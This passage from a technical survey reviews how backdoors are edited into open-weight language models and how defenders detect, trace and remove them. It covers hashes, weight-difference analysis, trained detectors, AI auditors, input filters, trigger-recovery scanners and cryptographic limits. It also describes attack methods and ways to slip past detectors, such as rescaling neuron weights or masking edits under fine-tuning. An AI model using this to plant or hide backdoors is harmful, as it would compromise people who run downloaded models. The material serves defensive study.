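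Later changes can also activate a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes SMOKE, a backdoor that stays inactive until someone merges the model with another. On Llama-3.1-8B, its attack success rate was 0% before any change and 0.83% after light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. After 8-bit quantisation, it was 91.67% with the trigger and 72.50% without it. Most of that increase did not depend on the trigger, so quantisation mainly damaged the model's safety training. Testing only the downloaded checkpoint would have missed this problem in the quantised version.

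## Checking the weights for signs of editing

An edited model file contains the edit even when the trigger is never used, so a defender can look for the edit without knowing the trigger. How much the defender can learn from the weights depends on what they can compare them with. The best options are a hash or signature from the original publisher, or a reference model (a trusted copy of the original), but many people have only the suspect checkpoint.

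### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short number called a digest. Changing even one byte of the file changes the digest. Someone who downloads a checkpoint can compute its digest and compare it with the one the publisher lists. If the two match, the file is the one the publisher released. This check detects edits of any size, including the one by DeepSeek Flash that changed only 6,144 parameters.

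The listed digest has to come from the publisher. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a digest supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is safe, since an attacker can compute one as easily as anyone else. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since. Zeng and colleagues recommend also signing a fuller record of the model's origins, earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues, who had DeepSeek Flash design their backdoors, also call for signed histories and file digests.

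A signature cannot show that the publisher's own model is clean. If an insider edits the weights before release, the backdoored model gets a genuine signature. A redistributor can also sign an edited copy under their own name. Mithril Security's "EleuterAI" upload could have carried a valid signature from "EleuterAI", and a user who overlooked the missing letter might have overlooked it in the signature too. Checking a signature verifies the weights only at that moment, so Zeng and colleagues advise repeating the check after deployment.

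Hashes are less useful for altered copies, which many people use. A 4-bit version or a fine-tune of a model has a different digest from the original even if nobody has tampered with it. If the maker of a compressed copy names the exact software and settings, a defender may be able to repeat the conversion from the official release and compare digests. Otherwise, the defender has to trust the maker or examine the weights.

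### Subtracting a reference model

A defender with a reference model can subtract its weights from the suspect ones, matrix by matrix. Any matrix that nobody changed gives exactly zero. A matrix with a rank-one edit gives $\Delta = rw^\top$, which we can rewrite as

$$\Delta = \|r\|\,\|w\|\left(\frac{r}{\|r\|}\right)\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)^\top$$

The two vectors in brackets have length one, so this is already the singular value decomposition of $\Delta$, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each. $\Delta$ has only one piece, so its only non-zero singular value is $\|r\|\,\|w\|$. In the earlier worked example, $r$ was $(0, 2)$ and $w$ was $(0.2, 0.8)$, so the singular value is about 1.65. In a real model, rounding the edited weights for storage would add many tiny singular values.

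The output matrix of an MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 singular values, and ordinary full fine-tuning changes the weights in nearly all of the corresponding directions, in every layer. If the difference between the suspect weights and the original weights has one large singular value in one matrix and zeros everywhere else, somebody almost certainly edited the model deliberately. The edit may not be malicious, because correcting an outdated fact with ROME leaves the same pattern. The two vectors whose outer product $rw^\top$ equals the difference give some idea of the edit's purpose, since the edit adds $r$ to the layer's output and $w$ determines which keys activate it.

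Other editing methods also make limited changes to the weights. MEMIT's update to each matrix has at most one non-zero singular value per edited association. By the same reasoning, BadEdit, which uses 15 triggered examples and up to 15 clean ones, changes three matrices with updates that each have at most 30 non-zero singular values. Lazarus changes only the weights of a few neurons in one layer.

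Subtracting the original model's weights from the edited model's can expose an edit that barely affects ordinary outputs. Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, so that it produced a short marker after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. But the weights differed in only two matrices, and the largest change to a row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

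### How honest changes can bury an edit

Subtracting the original weights from the suspect checkpoint's is much less conclusive when the two are supposed to differ. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original, using a rule that flags a model if a few rows changed far more than the rest or if the change is concentrated in a few directions.

| Version | Matrices changed | Largest row change (standard deviations above average) | Flagged |
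|---|---|---|---|
| Edited backdoor | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor from fine-tuning on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Honest fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The rule flagged the honest model too, so a flag is not evidence of malice. The number of changed matrices does separate the edit from the other two, but an attacker could remove that clue by fine-tuning the model honestly after editing it.

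The difference is then $\Delta + F$, where $F$ is the change from fine-tuning. The edit stands out only if its singular value is large compared with those of $F$. If $F$ were random noise in an $n \times n$ matrix, its largest singular value would be about $2/\sqrt{n}$ of its total size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), or about 3% for $n = 4{,}096$. A rank-one edit has one nonzero singular value, which equals its total size, so it could stand out even if its total size were a twentieth of the noise's.

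Rounding errors from quantisation are fairly similar to random noise, so an edit may remain visible in a compressed copy. Fine-tuning hides an edit better because its changes are more concentrated. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that in three fine-tuned models, the 16 largest singular values accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical MLP output matrix. An edit would have to be about a tenth as large as the whole fine-tuning change to match the average of those 16 values.

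Merging the edited model with another should make the edit harder to detect, because averaging halves the edit and adds half of the other model's differences from the reference. If the other model is public and its share in the merge is known, the defender can subtract those differences too. How well merging hides an edit in practice seems to be an open question.

### Asking what the change does

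Harmless fine-tuning also produces large, concentrated changes, so checking what a change does may be more useful than measuring its size. Bulut tested this on versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, that had been fine-tuned to write code. Some had a backdoor that made the code send web requests to the wrong address. The defender had the original model, some clean fine-tunes for comparison and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

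A language model scores every possible next token by comparing its final vector with one stored vector per token. Bulut's script compares the main directions of the weight change with these stored vectors. It also calculates how the last MLP layer's output has changed at tokens that matter for the task. The script then produces a one-page list of the tokens that the fine-tuning affects most and how many clean fine-tunes affect them in the same way. A language model then reads the page and the description, and judges whether the fine-tuning did anything suspicious.

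It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the redirection correctly in all 40. When Bulut removed the rows of the page that showed the redirection, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. When the description said that the redirection was intended, it flagged only one. A detector based only on the size or shape of a change could not have taken that description into account.

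The method was less successful on other backdoors. It found 11 of the 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of the 15 that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed one character. It also missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. The language model may not be necessary, because a simple script that read the same page did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

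All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and Bulut did not test edited ones. An edit to a late layer might be easier to read this way, because its output vector $r$ would be close to the vectors of the tokens it promotes. In a middle layer, $r$ might not resemble any token's vector, because later layers still process it.

Earlier experiments by Bulut suggest that backdoored models are much easier to detect when there is a clean model to compare them with. A language model received the weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, along with tools to analyse them, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

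### EditScope: recovering the edited answer

A defender who doesn't have the original weights $W$ has only $W + \Delta$ and cannot isolate the edit $\Delta$. The overall size of the matrix is little help, because an edit may barely change it. In 10 of the 17 sessions where DeepSeek Flash used a low-rank update, the edit changed the size of the most affected matrix by less than 1%.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed EditScope to infer from an edited matrix the answer that the edit planted. They made 600 edits to facts and trained part of the model on the results. For ROME, they trained the block containing the edited matrix, except for the matrix itself. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change several blocks, they trained the block just before the edited ones. In each training example, they put an edited matrix into the model, gave the model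 the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained it to output that edit's answer. Since the input tokens never changed, the model had to get the answer from the matrix.

The table shows how often EditScope named the planted answer for edits it was not trained on, both for kinds of fact in its training data and for new kinds.

| Editing method | Model | Familiar kinds of fact | New kinds of fact |
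|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope was more than 88% accurate on all four models edited with ROME or a close variant of it, but it almost never worked on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues think this is because the planted answer is less dominant in the weights after an AlphaEdit update. ROME tends to make the new answer overwhelmingly likely, which leaves a stronger trace.

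These figures may overstate how useful EditScope is in practice. Youssef and colleagues trained it on edits to the original model, but a defender who has the original could subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see what changed. A defender without the original would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect weights, which is a different and possibly harder task. The defender also needs some idea of which layers the attacker changed and which method they used.

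### Telling edited matrices from unedited ones

EditScope assumes that the matrix has been edited, so Youssef and colleagues also describe a way to check whether it has been. They found that a ROME edit often dominates the largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix. On GPT2-XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The similarity was 0.77 on GPT-J but only 0.20 on Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several pieces.

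To test a matrix, they remove its largest pieces one at a time, up to 15, and let the model continue 100 passages of unrelated text after each removal. If the matrix has been edited, the removals should change the continuations more. On GPT-J, each passage had an average of 2.46 different continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. On Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. These averages show a real difference between the groups, but do not tell a defender how often the test would misjudge a single model. (The same removals can also reverse some edits.)

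A simpler sign of editing in the older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, is that the rows of the edited matrix become much more alike. Every row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same vector, so the update moves each row either along that vector or directly against it. The rows became more alike in these two models because more than 80% of them moved the same way. For one kind of fact on GPT2-XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved each way and the effect disappeared.

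Youssef and colleagues tested all of these methods only on edited facts, not on triggers. EditScope might carry over to BadEdit's film-review backdoor, which has a one-word answer to recover. It is less clear what EditScope would recover from an edit that switches off refusals, because such an edit plants no particular answer. SteerEdit also uses a projection like AlphaEdit's, which could make its edits similarly hard to trace.

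### The detectors built for Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues tested their detectors on edits with triggers, using 114 checkpoints edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public ones. None of the detectors had a reference model.

One detector looks for unusual neurons in the last MLP layer. In current models, each neuron has two input rows, $g$ and $p$, and adds

$$\sigma(g^\top x)\,(p^\top x)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where $d$ is its output column. The value of $\sigma(z)$ is never larger in size than $z$, so the length of this vector is at most $\|g\|\,\|p\|\,\|d\|\,\|x\|^2$. If a neuron has to add a vector of length $c$ to force the next token of a command, then

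$$\|g\|\,\|p\|\,\|d\| \ge \frac{c}{\|x\|^2}$$

A neuron that does this job alone must therefore have at least one long weight vector. If $m$ neurons share the job equally, the minimum for each neuron falls by a factor of $m$. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this result for whole commands.

Their detector combines the product of the three lengths with four other measurements. One is whether the neuron ranks near the top or bottom of its layer on all three lengths. The others measure whether its two input rows point the same way, whether its output column points towards a single token, and how long that column is. They trained a simple classifier on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66 (35 edited and 31 clean).

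| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three lengths | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Agreement of the three rankings | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| Alignment of the two input rows | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Alignment of the output column with a token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Length of the output column | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). It would probably catch a smaller share of new attacks. All 114 edited checkpoints were variations on six combinations of model and trigger, and Zeng and colleagues split them at random, so the test checkpoints closely resembled the training ones. The false positive rate is imprecise because it is based on only three errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 26%.

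### AI systems as auditors

Zeng and colleagues also gave each checkpoint to two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each audit was a new session of up to two hours, in which the auditor could inspect the weights and run the model. The auditor was not given the trigger or the command and could not look anything up. It could answer that the checkpoint was edited, that it was clean, or that it could not tell.

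| Auditor | Actual status | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.81% | 0% | 27.19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 0.97% | 0% | 99.03% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.14% | 41.23% | 2.63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.94% | 93.20% | 4.85% |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model as edited. GPT-6 Astra did so once and Claude Opus 5.5 twice. But GPT-6 Astra never labeled any checkpoint clean, and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 47 edited models clean, along with 96 that were in fact clean. A flag from either auditor is therefore worth investigating, while a "clean" label from Claude Opus 5.5 is only modest evidence that a model is unedited.

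An earlier trial shows how easily a hint can distort this kind of test. An older model, Claude Opus 5, found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint and recovered the planted output, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions had included an example of a suspicious neuron that happened to be one of the seven. When given the clean version of the edited model in a second session, Claude Opus 5 mistook a normal feature of transformers for tampering.

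### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, using many examples of each. Most recent work of this kind concerns LoRA adapters, which people share as separate small files. An adapter contains only the change to the base model, so the defender can examine it directly, whereas isolating the change in an edited base model requires subtracting the original weights. Every LoRA adapter is low-rank, so low rank in an adapter is not evidence of a backdoor.

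*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a classifier that uses the singular values and other statistics of an adapter's attention matrices. The classifier had 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three model families.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested a detector, also called Z-PEFT, on attacks that were not used to train it. The detector calculates similar statistics separately for each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within the attention part. They trained it on adapters for sorting news articles, using one of four poisoning attacks at a time. They report the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was at least 0.998 for the attack used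 in training, but between 0.601 and 0.996 for the others.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. For three of the four training attacks, it scored between 0.37 and 0.64, even when tested on the attack it was trained on. Pitzalis and colleagues had less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, but a drop from perfect accuracy to roughly chance is too large to ignore. A detector can apparently learn features of one collection of adapters that have little to do with backdoors in general.

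Neither study tested edited base models. Z-PEFT needs labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as training-free. To use the same approach against editing, a defender would first have to build a varied collection of edited models.

### What a 9.7% false-positive rate means

The Lazarus detector's false-positive rate of 9.7% would make it very hard to use on a site that scans every upload. Suppose the site scans 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 is edited. The detector would catch about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints, but it would also flag about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would be edited.

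In general, if a share $\pi$ of checkpoints is edited, and a detector flags a share $t$ of the edited ones and $f$ of the clean ones, the number of false alarms per catch is

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{t\,\pi}$$

The table applies this to the detectors that have enough published results, again assuming one bad checkpoint in 1,000.

| Detector | Bad checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | False alarms per catch |
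|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus feature detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 35 |
| Bulut's method | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 13 |

The ranking is uncertain because one more false accusation would double GPT-6 Astra's figure. In addition, Bulut's method used a trusted base model and looked for a different kind of backdoor.

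Nobody knows what share of public checkpoints has been edited, and it may be far below one in 1,000. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models among 3.27 million, all of which had been tampered with outside the weights. If edited checkpoints were equally rare, the Lazarus detector would raise about 69,000 false alarms for each edited checkpoint it caught.

The same detector is much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If one in ten of the checkpoints examined has been edited, the detector raises only about one false alarm for each edited checkpoint it catches. A site could also use the detector to choose which models get a slower audit. The combined false-positive rate would be higher than the product of the two separate rates, because a strange but harmless neuron could trigger both checks.

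If one in 1,000 checkpoints has been edited, a detector that catches 91.4% of edits would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% to raise no more than one false alarm per catch. Demonstrating that rate would require testing the detector on about 3,300 clean checkpoints without a single false alarm. Tanveer's scanner, which can also work without a reference model, is much further from that rate. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but labelled all 17 clean ones "suspicious".

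### Detectors tuned to one kind of edit

The Lazarus detector examines only the last MLP layer, so it cannot detect edits to other layers, where most of the methods in earlier sections make their changes. Even in the last layer, a rank-one update to the output matrix spreads a small change over many neurons and may not make any of them look unusual. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on their own family of edits.

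An attacker who knows how the detector works can also avoid parts of it. Multiplying a neuron's input row $p$ by 10 and dividing its output column $d$ by 10 leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the attacker can make a suspiciously long output column look normal. This rescaling doesn't change the product of the three lengths, but a check using only that product flagged 45.2% of the clean checkpoints.

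*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger, using only the weights of a fine-tuned model. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and for 12 of 14 when the attacker kept the early layers frozen during training. But when the attacker froze more layers and then filled them with changes designed to mislead the scan, the method found none of 16 backdoors. In eight of those models the changes were just random noise of the right size, and the backdoor still worked every time.

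## Looking for a hidden trigger by running the model

A defender who learns nothing from the weights can still run the model and examine its inputs, outputs and internal activations. Finding a backdoor this way is difficult because it leaves few traces until someone supplies the trigger. Detection methods therefore assume something about the trigger, the attacker's goal or how the attacker installed the backdoor. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on backdoors installed through poisoned training, so how well they work against an edited backdoor depends on whether those assumptions still hold.

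### Removing improbable words from the input

A rare, meaningless trigger word makes a sentence harder to predict. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built an input filter on this fact. A small language model, GPT-2, computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole input. The filter then deletes each word in turn, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and gives the word a suspicion score:

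$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

It removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the suspect model.

On three classification tasks, the filter lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about 1 point. In one test on film reviews, the ASR fell from 100% to 38%. The filter removed the trigger from 690 of the 912 reviews. The attack still succeeded on 18% of those and on all of the others. Some of the 18% were probably mistakes the model would have made anyway.

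The models in these tests were small classifiers trained on poisoned data. But the filter doesn't use the suspect model, so it should remove the same trigger word just as often when the backdoor comes from an edit.

The filter depends on the trigger looking out of place. When the trigger was a complete sentence of ordinary words, the ASR on film reviews fell by only 22 to 34 points. MEGen chooses a word that fits the surrounding instruction, and a topic trigger has no single word to remove. An agent's input is full of file paths and code, so the ordinary strings that activate Lazarus would hardly stand out. Removing every improbable string would stop the agent from doing its job.

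### Testing whether an input switches off refusals

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger. The defender first picks a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends an input, BEAT adds it after the probe, samples the first ten words of ten replies, and compares them with replies to the probe alone. An input with the trigger makes many of the refusals disappear, while an ordinary input leaves them mostly unchanged. BEAT needs only the model's text output, so it also works through an API.

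Yi and colleagues compared BEAT with a version of ONION that scores whole inputs. The table gives the probability that each method scores a random triggered input above a random untriggered one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, and the ranges cover two sets of harmful requests.

| Trigger | ONION | BEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | 43.1–67.0% | 99.7–99.8% |
| Short phrase | 93.3–96.7% | 99.7–99.8% |
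| Long text | 95.2–95.5% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 75.8% | 93.7% |

ONION did well on the short phrase because the phrase was made up of invented Latin-sounding words. At a 5% false alarm rate, ONION caught at most 4% of the single-word triggers, while BEAT caught all of them.

All of these backdoors came from training, but BEAT should also work against JailbreakEdit and DualEdit, which likewise aim to switch off refusals for any harmful request. SafetyEdit might be harder to catch because its trigger sends a signal only to later tokens, and BEAT places the probe before the user's input, where the signal cannot reach it. A defender could try placing the probe both before and after the input. BEAT would not help against a backdoor that changes a film review's label or inserts a command, because neither affects refusals.

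### Searching for an input that forces an output

BEAT can act only once someone uses the trigger. To check a model in advance, a defender has to find the trigger or something close enough to activate the backdoor. For each label a classifier can give, the defender can search for a short input that forces the model to give that label in any context. If one label is much easier to force than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The search doesn't depend on poisoned data, so it could in principle expose a classifier edited with BadEdit.

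The search is much harder with a model that writes free text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers, and the defender does not know which output to look for. Yi and colleagues point out that a backdoor that stops the model from refusing requests has no fixed output, because the reply depends on the request.

Some scanners look for the planted output first, relying on each token of a fixed output to strongly predict the next. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested one such scanner on poisoned models that repeated a fixed phrase. It detected 43% to 92% of the models in three families, and its runs on a fourth family did not finish within 24 hours. This approach would probably miss Lazarus. Its neurons respond only when both the trigger and the preceding part of the command are present, so the start of the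 command alone should not make the model complete it.

Knowing a backdoor's output may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for a vector that produces the known behaviour when added inside the model, then tried to interpret that vector. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

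### Recovering a trigger from memorised training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the outputs.
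3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and scores each one. A candidate scores well if later tokens attend to it very little, if it makes the model's output more predictable, and if that output differs from the usual one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the replies.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. With a sample this small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

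The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Rank-one edits also respond to inputs that partly match the trigger, so partial triggers might work on them too. Partial triggers are less likely to work on single-neuron edits, which have a threshold.

The scanner's first step probably wouldn't make an edited model reveal its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, as all 47 of their backdoored models did. BadEdit computes keys and values from its triggered examples but never trains the model to write those examples. Its update acts mainly on keys that resemble the trigger's, and the opening marker alone is unlikely to produce such a key. Lazarus can use gradient descent to refine its neurons,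 but this trains them to produce the command rather than the trigger. The scanner would then have no useful candidates to score. This is an inference from how the edits work, since Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no edited models.

The later steps might still be useful if the candidates came from somewhere else, such as a list of rare words. But the attention score could be misleading, because later tokens mostly ignored the trigger in the poisoned models, whereas with JailbreakEdit they attended more to it as the developers targeted more openings. The fourth step would also need harmful requests, because a backdoor that only switches off refusals may not change the answers to ordinary questions.

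Even poisoned models do not always reproduce their training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorisation. Another approach, described in *From Poisoned to Aware*, uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger. It is unclear whether this would work for a rule that someone wrote into the weights.

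Recovering the trigger also helps with repair. For example, the removal method in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) requires a known trigger.

### Comparing internal activations

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a trained imitation of it, and does not rely on memorised text. They take a model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate only the suspect model's normal behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. The highest-ranked groups should give the defender a clue to what activates the backdoor.

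In one test, enthusiasm for Harry Potter was the trigger. The difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary average on triggered prompts, and 3.7 on near-miss prompts. On a ranking score for the top ten groups, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.74, while random ordering scored 0.01. The method scored only 0.34 on a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. A general collection of prompts is likely to include some about fantasy novels, but few that resemble an arbitrary string.

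The suspect models in these tests were trained rather than edited. The method might suit an edit with a topic trigger, such as Concept-ROT, but it would be less useful against one triggered by a rare word. If the suspect model is an edited copy of a known model, the defender can skip the training and compare it with the original. After a rank-one edit to a single layer, that layer's output for a key $x$ differs from the original's by exactly $r(w^\top x)$, so the defender could search a large body of text for inputs that make $w^\top x$ unusually large. The extra training becomes useful when later fine-tuning has changed the rest of the model.

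Detecting that a backdoor is active is easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that used a model's activations to rank triggered cases above ordinary ones over 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models that switched to French or German when triggered. But the researchers in that study already knew the triggers, and some features that detected the trigger did not control the model's response.

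### Has this fact been edited?

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier to tell whether a model's answer came from its original training or from a later edit. For each question, the classifier received the last layer's vector at the final token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It learned from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts that the classifier detected with the share of facts it flagged as edited that had been edited. Ranges cover two sets of facts. MEND and MALMEN use a second neural network to compute the weight change.

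| Editing method | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 92.7–96.6% | 90.7–98.0% |
| MEMIT | 74.2–74.5% | 77.9–88.7% |
| MEND | 53.6–72.5% | 59.4–81.4% |
| MALMEN | 67.7–70.4% | 62.0–76.0% |
| None (unedited model) | 49.6–49.8% | 46.2–48.0% |

ROME edits were the easiest to detect because ROME makes the model assign an unusually high probability to the new answer. The classifier did not need examples of edits to the suspect model. After training on edits to the original GPT2-XL, it scored 95% on one set of facts when tested on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version.

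These results may make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers tested only successful edits and knew which editing method had produced them. In a follow-up on malicious edits, Mao and colleagues also detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy on GPT2-XL, but their classifier generalised poorly to editing methods missing from its training data.

The defender also has to know what to ask. This kind of classifier might have caught Mithril Security's edit if someone had asked who first walked on the moon. If the backdoor uses a separate trigger word, the defender would have to include that word in the question, because without it the edit has little effect on the activations or probabilities. The classifier could help to confirm a suspected trigger, or flag an answer while the backdoor is active, but it cannot find an unknown trigger by itself. An edit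 that makes many different openings more likely, as JailbreakEdit does, might also leave a weaker sign of overconfidence than an edit that gives a fact one new answer.

### Theoretical limits

Querying a model cannot reveal every backdoor. If the trigger is a secret 128-bit password, a trillion random guesses have about a $3 \times 10^{-27}$ chance of finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a stronger result using digital signatures. Their backdoored model gives the attacker's answer when its input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody else can find, in any realistic amount of time, an input on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ.

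This result applies to a defender who can only query the model. Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, even if they can't forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from a defender who has the weights and the training data. That proof covers specific learning algorithms that use random features, where the attacker tampers with the random numbers.

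Later work extends these ideas to language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a backdoor with a hidden key directly into a model's weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites their work but studies poisoning, and its result favours the defender. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers using $m$ labelled examples, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them about as well. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

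Kaneko tested two rules based on secret keys in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's proof gives little reassurance about backdoors installed by editing. It assumes that information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, but an attacker who edits the model changes its weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has a supply of examples containing the trigger, which defenders usually lack.

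The cryptographic results apply to backdoors with a particular construction, so they don't show that rank-one edits are undetectable. When Goldwasser and colleagues write that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, they mean that no method can catch every backdoor. Their backdoor checks a signature, which takes many nonlinear steps, whereas a rank-one edit responds partly to inputs that partly match the trigger, and these partial responses can help a search find it. The proofs also don't rule out comparing the weights with those of a reference model.

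A backdoor edited into a model's weights can be very hard to find by querying the model, even if it uses no cryptography. Sutton and colleagues proved this for stealth edits with randomly chosen triggers.

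## Removing an edited backdoor and limiting its damage

The surest way to remove an edited backdoor is to replace the checkpoint with a trusted copy of the original model. This works wherever the edit is and whatever it does, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Someone who fine-tuned the edited checkpoint can redo the fine-tuning on the original if they still have the data.

Replacing the model doesn't undo what the backdoor has already done. A command planted with Lazarus can download a program that keeps running after the model is replaced, so the defender also has to clean the computer and change any passwords the agent could read.

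A trusted original is not always available. The maker of a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy may not have published the training data or even named the base model. Going back to the base model would also lose whatever the fine-tuning added. If an insider made the edit before release, only an earlier internal checkpoint would help.

A defender who has the base model but wants to keep the fine-tuning could restore only the matrix that looks edited. This removes the edit along with any fine-tuning of that matrix. The defender would then need to test whether the rest of the model still works well with the restored matrix.

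### Rebuilding a matrix from its smaller pieces

Youssef and colleagues found a way to reverse many fact edits using only the edited weights. They split the edited matrix $W'$ into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and rebuild it without the first $k$:

$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \widetilde{W} = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

This needs no training, no list of suspect facts and no copy of the original. It relies on the edit being large compared with the matrix's own pieces. Let $s$ be the largest singular value of the original matrix and $\|\Delta\|$ the size of a rank-one edit. Standard inequalities for singular values give

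$$\sigma_1 \ge \|\Delta\| - s, \qquad \sigma_2 \le s$$

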